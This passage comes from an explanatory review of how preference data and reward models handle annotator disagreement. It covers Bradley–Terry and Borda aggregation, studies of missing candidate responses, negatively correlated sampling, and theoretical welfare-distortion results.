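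In the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, three crowdworkers labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal and, for posts they thought harmful, highlighted the words that decided it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined posts on which annotators split between hateful and offensive. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This looks more like a disagreement about what counts as hateful than a failure to read the post. But each annotator labelled a post only once, and might have chosen a different label on another day.

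### More than one acceptable answer

Asking which response is better also fails to record when a person would be content with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge separately whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. The prompts concerned matters on which Malaysians of different backgrounds might differ, including religion, language and work. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants. Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time.

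One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A method that keeps only the winner discards the second reply, even though most participants accepted it. Chua and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose can create the consensus it appears to measure, since a forced choice always produces a winner.

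The 79% adds little to the fact that participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. The three responses were also supposed to take different positions, but on sensitive prompts they sometimes converged on cautious, hedged answers, which would make it easy to accept several. Chua and colleagues do show that participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to side with the majority, and many gave coherent reasons.

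Their argument still matters for house style. If most people would be happy with either necklace reply, they lose little when a model always writes the short one, even if they split evenly when forced to choose. But people can accept two answers and still much prefer one. Indifference also can't explain the stronger-than-slight preference in every diverging pair, though it may explain some of the opposing judgments.

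### Repeating the comparison

Self-agreement, the chance that a person makes the same choice twice, can separate explanations that a single round of judgments cannot. Take three populations that would each choose the short necklace reply 75% of the time:

| Population | Two different people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters firmly want the short reply, one quarter the long one | 62.5% | 100% |
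| Half firmly want the short reply, half choose at random | 62.5% | 75% |
| Everyone leans mildly towards the short reply | 62.5% | 62.5% |

If people agree with their own earlier judgments much more often than with each other's, they have lasting differences. If both rates of agreement are the same, the disagreement could be random variation around a shared preference.

A good experiment would need more than one repeated pair. To isolate length, researchers would write long and short versions of the same content for many prompts and show them to the same annotators. This would show whether an annotator prefers short responses in general or only on certain topics, such as necklaces but not moles or hot pots. The researchers would also need to repeat the comparisons with the response order reversed, after waiting long enough for annotators to forget their first answers. No published study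 appears to have done all of this for response style, but several have done parts of it.

The closest match to ordinary preference labelling is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like answers that draw on a chatbot's memory of them. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without, and chose the one they would rather receive. Ten participants returned three days later to judge 75 of the same pairs, and they chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though the gap could be chance in such a small sample. Even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time, which is a reason for caution when a single strong judgment makes a MultiPref pair count as diverging.

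Self-agreement could be 68% even if people had no stable wants of their own. If everyone had the same 80% chance of preferring one particular answer in each pair, self-agreement would also be 68%. Ruling that out would require comparing different people's judgments of the same pairs, but here each person judged answers to their own queries.

In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators repeated a set of judgments after a month and were less consistent about style than about content. But the style question asked which text better matched a given author's writing, so it tested recognition more than taste. People do seem able to see differences in form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings correlated more strongly with one another for form (0.69) than for meaning (0.45).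 Their ratings were also stable when they later saw the same pairs in reverse order. If people perceive form this consistently, unstable style preferences probably arise when they decide how much a difference matters.

The study with the longest gap between repeated judgments is *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), which studied computer science researchers using a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. For each query, the researchers ticked the changes they wanted from a list of eight, some about style, such as explaining concepts with analogies. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their earlier queries. Their new choices predicted their old ones with an average F1 score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.5. Individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95.

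*DRACULA* also provides the best evidence that people's wants differ in a lasting way. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict which changes a researcher would tick on new queries. It scored 0.68 when given that researcher's own earlier choices and 0.60 when given the same number of choices drawn from all the researchers. If all the researchers had the same preferences, one person's history should have been no more useful than a mixture. The advantage is modest, and it covers choices about content and scope as well as style.

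Some of the changes of mind had good reasons. One researcher first asked for a report on fall detection to begin with concise definitions because they suited its intended audience. Five months later, the same researcher rejected them, already knowing what a fall is and now picturing the report as private reading. This counts as instability in a test–retest score, but the researcher had a clear want both times, and it depended on who would read the report, which the query didn't mention.

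## Wants that annotators are never offered

Even a firm, lasting want does not show up in preference data if none of the candidate responses meets it. Suppose both necklace replies had been numbered lists of about 350 words. An annotator who wanted two sentences would still have had to choose one of the lists, and the label would look like any other vote for a list.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why hiring more annotators can't fix this. Suppose part of a response's score depends on a feature f, such as how much the response draws on religious faith, and training has to learn its weight w:

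r_A − r_B = w · (f_A − f_B) + everything else

If the two responses in every pair have the same f, the first term is always zero and every value of w fits the judgments equally well. A developer who keeps a three-to-one split can see that someone disagreed, but no way of combining judgments can recover a preference that annotators had no chance to express. Near-duplicate candidates can also distort the scores of the responses that annotators do see.

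Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that ordinary preference data misses some wants because annotators aren't shown replies that meet them. For example, when a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies hardly ever produces the religious one, annotators rarely get the chance to choose it.

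### 15,000 people and 21 models

The study, carried out mainly at Meta, measures values on two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and favour reason, individual autonomy and social change.
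- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values put economic and physical security first, and go with low trust and low tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, equality for women and LGBTQ+ people, openness to foreigners and a say in public decisions.

These values can appear in ordinary answers. When asked in English to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity. Its answer in Hindi emphasized free access, accuracy and saving time, which is closer to the survival end.

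The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and for each one chose among four short responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked three of the responses to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balanced middle, and the fourth was the model's default answer. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two scales above. A choice at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a choice at the other end 0. Participants' average scores clustered around the balanced point but varied widely within every country and differed little between countries.

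The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, which answered freely. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced response and scored it on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of both scales. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. On responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge was right 80% to 84% of the time for the first scale and 88% to 91% for the second. That is accurate enough to detect a lean this broad, but not to rank the models against each other. The models are now old, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the newer ones.

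Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the models' English responses matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% may not have wanted anything the models failed to provide, because each person's score rests on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts that used the two scales, or roughly seven per scale if the split was even. The main analysis also drops every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so the average American has about three choices left per scale. Someone picking at random among the other three responses would score 0.5 or more on both scales about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were near 0.5, random picking would produce a figure close to the study's 41%.

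Italians chose the default answer 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, against the 25% expected by chance. The researchers left these choices out because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. When they put the choices back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a sizeable group in every country stayed on the survival side, and the traditional scale remained balanced. So the usual kind of answer suited many people, especially in the United States, but a substantial minority preferred something else when it was offered.

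### Why more random sampling adds little

The evidence on what models produce doesn't depend on how stable the participants' choices were. Annotators usually see at most four candidate responses. The study reports that 60% to 80% of sets of four sampled responses contained no traditional response or no survival-oriented one. Its averages across models are slightly more extreme for traditional values, with 15% of sets including a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one.

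A developer who wants more variety might first raise the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next token, or piece of text. At temperature T, a token's chance is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability the model gave it, so a higher T makes unlikely tokens more likely. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues found no steady relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses, at settings from zero to one. When they asked GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of one, the replies differed in wording, but all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), which studies why such settings often fail to produce meaningful variety, notes that trying to force more variety can also degrade the text.

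Sampling more responses would help. If each response independently had a 4% chance of being traditional, four responses would include at least one traditional response about 15% of the time. Reaching 60% would take about 23 responses, far more than anyone could reasonably ask an annotator to compare. The real number could be higher, because some prompts may almost never produce a traditional answer.

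Pooling models helps only if they have different tendencies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves and resemble one another on open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how it measured this. They found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas passed its similarity threshold because both responses answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original data still passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

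Their data also show that pooling responses from several models can add little variety. When 15 models from three companies wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. Four responses drawn at random from that pool would all feature a river about 42% of the time. The other metaphors included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, so the models could produce alternatives but rarely did so without being prompted for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

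### Asking for four different answers at once

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Ordinary sampling generates each response independently, so three secular replies don't make a fourth any less likely. The researchers instead asked one model, in a single prompt, to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The earlier responses are in the model's context when it generates the later ones, so it can make them different.

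For the procrastinating user, GPT-4o now produced one reply that offered to talk through the task, another that suggested starting with five minutes, and a third that presented slowing down as worthwhile in itself. Across models, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt named neither scale, but it did call for diverse values, so the result doesn't show that the same prompt would also vary length or layout.

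To find out whether better candidates improve training, the researchers took about 6,000 prompts from PRISM and simulated an annotator with one fixed want. For example, a GPT-4o judge always chose the most traditional of four candidates. They trained Llama models on these choices and used the same judge to see how often the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original's. A result of 50% means no change. They tested four methods:

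- Prompt steering, which shows the model ten preferred responses and changes no weights.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.
- DPO, after supervised fine-tuning.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also after fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Value wanted | Method | Ordinary samples, one model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
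|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| | DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| | GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| | DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| | GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Training on candidates from one model prompted for variety therefore taught the missing preferences much better than training on candidates sampled in the ordinary way from 21 models. The most likely reason is that when four candidates are equally secular, the choice of the "most traditional" is close to random, and training on the winner teaches the model to write much as it already does. The judge's mistakes don't explain the difference, since the same judge labelled all three datasets and scored all the results.

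The paper's claim that the new method improved every result is slightly too strong. For the smaller 8B model, prompt steering towards survival values reached 42.8%, compared with 49.4% using candidates from 21 models. The GRPO comparison is also uneven, because the researchers often used a weaker drift penalty with the new data, which left the model freer to change. The fine-tuning results don't have this problem and show the same pattern. The simulated annotator is a larger source of uncertainty, because it pursued a single value on every prompt. Real people are less consistent and might reject a traditional answer because it sounds forced.

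### From values to style

The survey can't show whether people want longer answers, because each prompt to Llama specified two or three sentences. A participant who wanted a full page had no way to say so, the same problem the study identifies in other data.

In ordinary preference data, missing options probably affect style less than values. Annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 could disagree about verbosity only because the candidates differed in length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its candidates differ, from the preferences its annotators express. They found that PRISM's candidates, which came from ordinary sampling of 21 models, varied in style, tone and willingness to answer.

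They found the opposite in Community Alignment, the public dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built with their new method. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. One model wrote all the candidate responses from a prompt that asked for diverse values, so the responses differ in subject matter but have a fairly consistent style. A developer who gives annotators more choice in one respect can evidently give them less in another.

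Even so, Community Alignment's annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Movva and colleagues estimated how much this feature affected each annotator's choices, and the estimates varied nearly twice as much as for any other feature. Lists were much more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. This is better evidence of lasting differences than the figures from Arena, because the researchers could follow the same person across many conversations (a median of 26 per annotator).

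Other researchers have since used the dataset mainly to study differences between people. *MixDPO* (2026) uses it to test a training method for mixed preferences, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) analyses it alongside PRISM. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset about values, uses this dataset's Indian and Brazilian judgments as a baseline. PRISM was unsuitable because it had only nine respondents from India and one from Brazil.

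A few projects have deliberately built candidate answers that differ in style. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write four varied answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. It defined eight users by combining preferences for simple or expert explanations, brief or detailed answers, and a friendly or impersonal tone. GPT-4o also made these users' choices, so the dataset is useful for testing methods but contains no evidence about what people want.

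*RMGAP* (2026), a test for reward models, controls the differences more tightly. It rates each response on five features, including formality, conciseness and technicality, with five levels for each. Any two of the four styles chosen for a prompt must differ by at least eight steps in total. For example, a terse, casual answer and a verbose, highly formal one would be far enough apart even if the other three features matched. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses dissimilar Reddit comments instead of model-written candidates.

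No published study appears to have combined these methods with a large human survey, or measured how often an ordinary set of four responses includes, say, a short answer in plain prose. Without that figure, it is unclear how many wants about style go unrecorded.

Even a carefully varied set of responses covers only the differences its designers thought of. In a small preliminary study, Zhang, Milli and colleagues let about 200 people per country describe a different response when none of the options suited them, and write their own ideal responses to four more prompts. PRISM asked its participants to write instructions for an AI model in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that these instructions averaged only 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first.

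## What one score does with divided opinions

Even when annotators have firm wants and see candidate responses that meet them, a standard reward model must give each response a single score. Critics of preference training often accurately call this averaging, but the training averages people's choices without accounting for how much they care.

### From vote shares to a score gap

Take a single pair of responses and keep every label. If a share p of annotators prefer response A, the average Bradley–Terry loss at a score gap of g is

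−p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(g))

This is lowest when σ(g) = p, so the best gap is

g = log(p / (1 − p))

When annotators split 60/40 between two responses, a Bradley-Terry reward model fits a score gap of 0.405 between them. A 90/10 split gives a gap of 2.20, and an even split gives zero. If the votes are first reduced to a majority label, even a 51/49 split and a 99/1 split look the same. With all the votes kept, the gap still can't distinguish firm but opposing wants from a mild preference that everyone shares. A distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each response, is meant to distinguish these two cases.

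The fitted gap also differs from the average of the annotators' own gaps. Suppose two annotators each choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model. One strongly prefers A, with a gap of 4, and the other mildly prefers B, with a gap of −1. They choose A 98% and 27% of the time, which averages 63%, so the fitted gap is 0.51, while the average of their own gaps is 1.5. The strong preference counts for little more than an ordinary one because nobody can choose A more than 100% of the time.

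### Ranking by Borda score

With three or more responses, one set of scores has to account for all the pairs at once. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their average chance of winning a comparison, called the Borda score. The theorem behind this result assumes unlimited judgments, spread equally over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

The proof is short. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z. At the lowest loss, a tiny change in the score of y makes no difference, which requires

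Σ P(y ≻ z) = Σ σ(r_y − r_z), summed over every other response z

The left side adds up y's actual vote shares, and the right side adds up the shares the scores predict. Dividing the left side by the number of other responses gives y's Borda score. Adding ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself, turns the right side into a sum over all the responses, including y. The right side is then the same function of r_y for every response y. That function rises with r_y, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward score.

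The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford a few years later. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking theorem in close to its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF. They describe an annotator's identity as "hidden context", something that affects the label but never reaches the reward model.

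By their formula, if each person chooses consistently, a response's Borda score is the share of the other responses that a person ranks below it, averaged over everyone. In effect, the reward model averages each response's position in people's rankings.

### When the compromise wins

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long reply. 55% of annotators rank them short, medium, long, and the other 45% rank them medium, long, short. The short reply wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average win rate, or Borda score, is 0.55. The medium reply wins 45% of the time against the short one and always beats the long one, so it scores 0.725. The long reply scores 0.225. The medium reply therefore comes first, although most annotators prefer the short one.

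The fitted scores are about 0.53 for medium, 0 for short and −0.99 for long. These scores predict that 63% of people prefer the medium reply to the short one, but only 45% do. No three scores can reproduce all three vote shares, and the best overall fit predicts the wrong majority in the closest comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example of the same kind, in which five people rank three colours and red wins under the Borda count even though three of the five put blue first.

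Majority-vote labels change the result. They turn every vote share above one half into 1 and every share below it into 0, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of head-to-head contests it wins. Ranking responses by the number of contests they win is called the Copeland rule. Here the short reply wins both of its contests and comes first. A developer who collapses the labels to reduce noise therefore also changes the voting rule and, in this example, the length of the favoured reply.

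The compromise doesn't always win when a developer keeps every label, and it doesn't always lose under majority-vote labels:

| Rankings in the population | Short | Medium | Long | First with every label | First with majority-vote labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% short, medium, long; 45% medium, long, short | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | Medium | Short |
| 60% short, medium, long; 40% long, medium, short | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Short | Short |
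| 45% short, medium, long; 35% long, medium, short; 20% medium first, evenly divided on second place | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Medium | Medium |

In the 60/40 population, the medium reply loses even though everyone ranks it second. The winner is the larger camp's favourite, which the smaller camp ranks last. In the population with three camps, only 20% rank the medium reply first, but it wins under both methods because neither of the other camps is a majority.

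*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of learned voting rules, suggests that some models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the training loss, since Borda smooths over sharp disagreement. That is plausible for populations where the medium reply wins, but in the 60/40 population the same loss favours one camp's taste outright. Which result a developer gets depends on how people rank their second and third choices, and a dataset with two responses per prompt contains little information about those rankings.

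Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who want the short reply pretended to like the medium one least, its score would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, and the short reply would win with 0.55. Few paid annotators have a stake in how a chatbot writes, so this probably matters more when a company trains on feedback from its own users.

It is less clear which voting rule real training approximates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majority preferences when a single person labels each comparison, as often happens in practice. But a reward model also learns from similar pairs. If it is trained on a thousand pairs of short and medium replies, each labelled by a different person, the 55/45 split reappears across those pairs, and the fit may be closer to Borda.

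### How strongly people care

A vote counts the same whether the voter cares a lot or hardly at all. Suppose 60% of users would gain 1 unit of benefit from getting response A instead of B, and the other 40% would lose 3. If everyone votes for the response that benefits them, A wins 60% of the vote and scores 0.405 higher than B, yet choosing A lowers the average benefit by 0.6. If the first group would instead gain 3 and the second lose 1, the votes would be the same, but choosing A would raise the average benefit by 1.4.

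Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but a low-income student could miss information they need to afford college.

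Ratings can preserve more information than comparisons about how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that regression, which learns the average rating, would favour the Pell Grant answer, because a few very high ratings could outweigh many slightly low ones. This works only if people use the rating scale in the same way, which they often don't.

Whether the medium-length compromise is a good choice also depends on this lost information. In the population where 55% rank the replies short, medium, long and 45% rank them medium, long, short, the larger group might value the short reply at 1, the medium one at 0.1 and the long one at 0, while the smaller group values medium at 0.2, long at 0.1 and short at 0. The short reply then has an average value of 0.55 and the medium one only 0.145, so the Borda winner, medium, is a poor choice. But if the rankings stay the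 same and the larger group values medium at 0.9 and the smaller group values it at 1, the medium reply's average rises to 0.945 and it is clearly the best.

Processing the labels differently can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which response has the higher average value. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the problem arises with just two annotators and two responses. If the annotator with a private gap of 4 had a gap of 40 instead, and the other annotator's gap stayed at −1, the overall vote for A would rise by less than one percentage point, while the average gap would rise from 1.5 to 19.5. An algorithm given only the votes could therefore be wrong by any amount.

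Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted ranking matches average value if people's disagreements behave like random noise with the same spread for every response. Taste in style probably breaks that condition fairly often, because a table or a row of emoji divides people more than a plain paragraph does.

### How much welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much value users could lose. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 means no value is lost, and a distortion of 4 means users could get, on average, only a quarter of what was possible.

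Their bounds depend on how consistently people choose, because inconsistency gives some information about how strongly they feel. If the users in the earlier example, who gain 1 or lose 3 from response A, choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the 60% who mildly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer B almost always pick B. A's share of the vote falls to 46%, and B wins, as it should. If everyone chose more consistently, as though all the gains and losses were three times larger, A would win again with 57%.

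Gölz and colleagues put each person's value for a response between 0 and 1, and assume that the person prefers x to y with probability σ(η · (value of x − value of y)), where η measures this consistency. At η = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Even at that η, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the achievable value when each person gives only one comparison and there are many possible responses. Borda guarantees less than that, but at least 16%. For large η, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to η/2 for the best possible method. For Borda, it grows at least as fast as η and at most as fast as η²/4.

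The limit on all methods comes from a population in which a few people care strongly about one response. At η = 5, about 5% of users might value that response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.02. Across all users, each response then has about an even chance of winning any comparison, so no method can identify the special response from the votes, even though its average value is about 2.5 times that of any other.

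These figures apply when nothing limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that with a penalty or limit on that movement, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the starting model hardly ever writes. The trained model must effectively choose between two other responses, a and b, whose scores mostly reflect how they did against c. A tiny minority loves b and picks it over c, which is enough to give b a higher score than a, even though a is worth far more on average. The distortion can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently of each other. The example requires the compared responses to be very different from what the starting model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match.

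These are all worst cases, and they don't show that any deployed model loses most of its potential value. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Haghtalab and others whose title calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". The impossibility result also depends on how little information developers collect from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator, or a choice of the best of three responses, can reveal much more about the population if its preferences have a suitably simple structure. Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when they care more.

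### Near-duplicate responses

A reply's Borda score depends on the alternatives, so adding a near-copy of one reply can change which of the others wins. Suppose 70% of people rank the replies short, medium, long and 30% rank them medium, long, short. The short reply scores 0.70 and beats the medium one, which scores 0.65. If a second long reply is added that differs from the first by a few words, the short reply still scores 0.70, but the medium reply rises to 0.77 because everyone prefers it to the added reply. The medium reply now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Majority-vote labels would keep the same order in this case, because most people prefer the short reply to each of the others.

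Language models readily produce near-duplicates, such as the four procrastination replies that all began "Of course!" Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to them, and illustrate this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued mentions of food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original descriptions gave romance the highest average score. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest instead.

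One proposal is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-identical long replies would then share roughly the weight of one, and the short reply would win again. In the Paris experiment, adding the copies hardly changed the weighted scores.

The experiment was designed to demonstrate the problem, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common such cases are. For style, it is harder to decide what counts as a duplicate. Halpern and colleagues list changes in verbosity among the surface differences that leave an answer essentially the same. If the similarity measure also treats them that way, a 50-word and a 350-word version of one explanation would share a single weight. The method assumes that people value near-copies almost equally, but someone who wants the short version may care most about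 length. A developer would need a measure that treats a reworded reply as a copy but a much shorter one as an alternative.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that a reward model can give each response any score. A real reward model uses the same weights for every response, so changing them to correct one score also changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a model which scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. Every standard voting rule, including Borda, avoids this.

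A small example, adapted from one by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how it can happen. Suppose that all annotators care about accuracy and detail, and that accuracy matters twice as much to them. There are three replies:

- Reply A has one unit more detail than reply B and the same accuracy.
- Reply C has 0.1 units less detail than B and 0.1 units more accuracy.

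Every annotator ranks A first, C second and B last, because C's extra accuracy matters more to them than the detail it lacks. Among scores of the form (weight × detail) + (weight × accuracy), where the squares of the weights add up to 1, the best fit has a weight of about 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on accuracy. This score ranks B above C, although every annotator prefers C.

A is far more detailed than B or C, so a heavy weight on detail greatly reduces the loss on two of the three comparisons. B and C are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely changes the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy liken the fixed size of the weights to a budget, which goes mostly to common kinds of comparison and large differences. Without that limit, the weights could grow until the model ranked all three pairs correctly. Ordinary training sets no such exact limit, but disagreement has a similar effect,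 because dissenting votes add to the loss when the gap between two scores gets too wide.

Majority-vote labels don't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule for this kind of weighted-sum model that uses only the majority result for each pair can reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same failure can also occur with more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer.

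This may not matter much for a reward model with billions of weights that also adjusts its features during training, because a more flexible model requires a more elaborate counterexample. Hollender and Kraiczy's construction needs 112 carefully placed responses for a polynomial of degree 10. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and neither paper looks for reversals in a deployed system.

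The budget explanation is still useful to anyone collecting data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a weighted-sum model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. If candidate responses usually differ a lot in length and only slightly in tone, the model may get tone wrong even when everyone agrees about it. This is a milder version of the problem that arises when a feature doesn't vary at all, so annotators never see what some users want.

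### Broad acceptability as an aim

The merged score can still be defended. When a user doesn't specify a length, the model has to settle the disagreement somehow. In the population split 55 to 45, Borda picks the medium reply, which gives everyone their first or second choice, whereas the short reply would give 45% of people their last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring a response that no group strongly objects to over one with a narrower majority behind it. The Malaysian participants who found several replies to the same prompt acceptable would probably be content with such a default.

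Ignoring strength of feeling also has advantages, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. The highest average isn't obviously a better goal either. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would think the first response fairer. But Borda doesn't reliably choose it, because comparing the two responses shows only that the population is evenly split between them.

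The defence is strongest for length, where most people can live with a middle option. It is weaker for underspecified tasks. There is no useful reply halfway between a speech by PostgreSQL and a database prompt, so a merged score will tend to favour whichever reading more annotators had in mind. The defence is also weaker for creative writing. The classic objection to Borda, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, is that it rewards bland candidates over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A poem that half the annotators put first and half put last scores 0.5, as does one that everybody ranks in the middle. The duller poem then wins if annotators in general find it slightly more tolerable.

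Borda also measures acceptability only against the replies in the comparison. The medium reply's 0.725 comes largely from beating a long reply that everyone likes less. Without the long reply, the short one wins, 55 to 45. A developer who relies on this defence would have to choose the candidates with some care and keep the individual labels, but many developers do neither. The individual labels are needed because majority-vote labels can make the larger camp's favourite win again.

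Even then, the argument justifies a default only for users about whom the model has no information. An applicant who mentions needing financial aid supplies the context that was hidden in the Pell Grant example. The right answer for that applicant no longer depends on what high-income students prefer, and a reward model can learn this if its training data includes such prompts and annotators judge them from the applicant's point of view.

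## Whether trained reward models notice disagreement

In theory, a reward model trained on every annotator's vote should give two responses very different scores when annotators are unanimous and equal scores when they are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues tested trained reward models and found that they mostly did not behave this way.

### Score gaps on agreed, tied and diverging pairs

The researchers trained separate Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each dataset, they trained one version on majority-vote labels and another on all the individual labels. They also trained both versions using regression on HelpSteer2, which has ratings. They tested two large public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, only on MultiPref, because their developers had trained both on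 parts of HelpSteer2.

Each test used 500 pairs kept out of training. On agreed pairs, no annotator rejected the majority's choice, though some may have called a tie. On tied pairs, most annotators called a tie. The other pairs in the comparison were diverging pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the response it scored higher. For most Bradley–Terry models, this is the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins, which is always at least 50%. For regression and Nemotron, it is the difference between the two scores.

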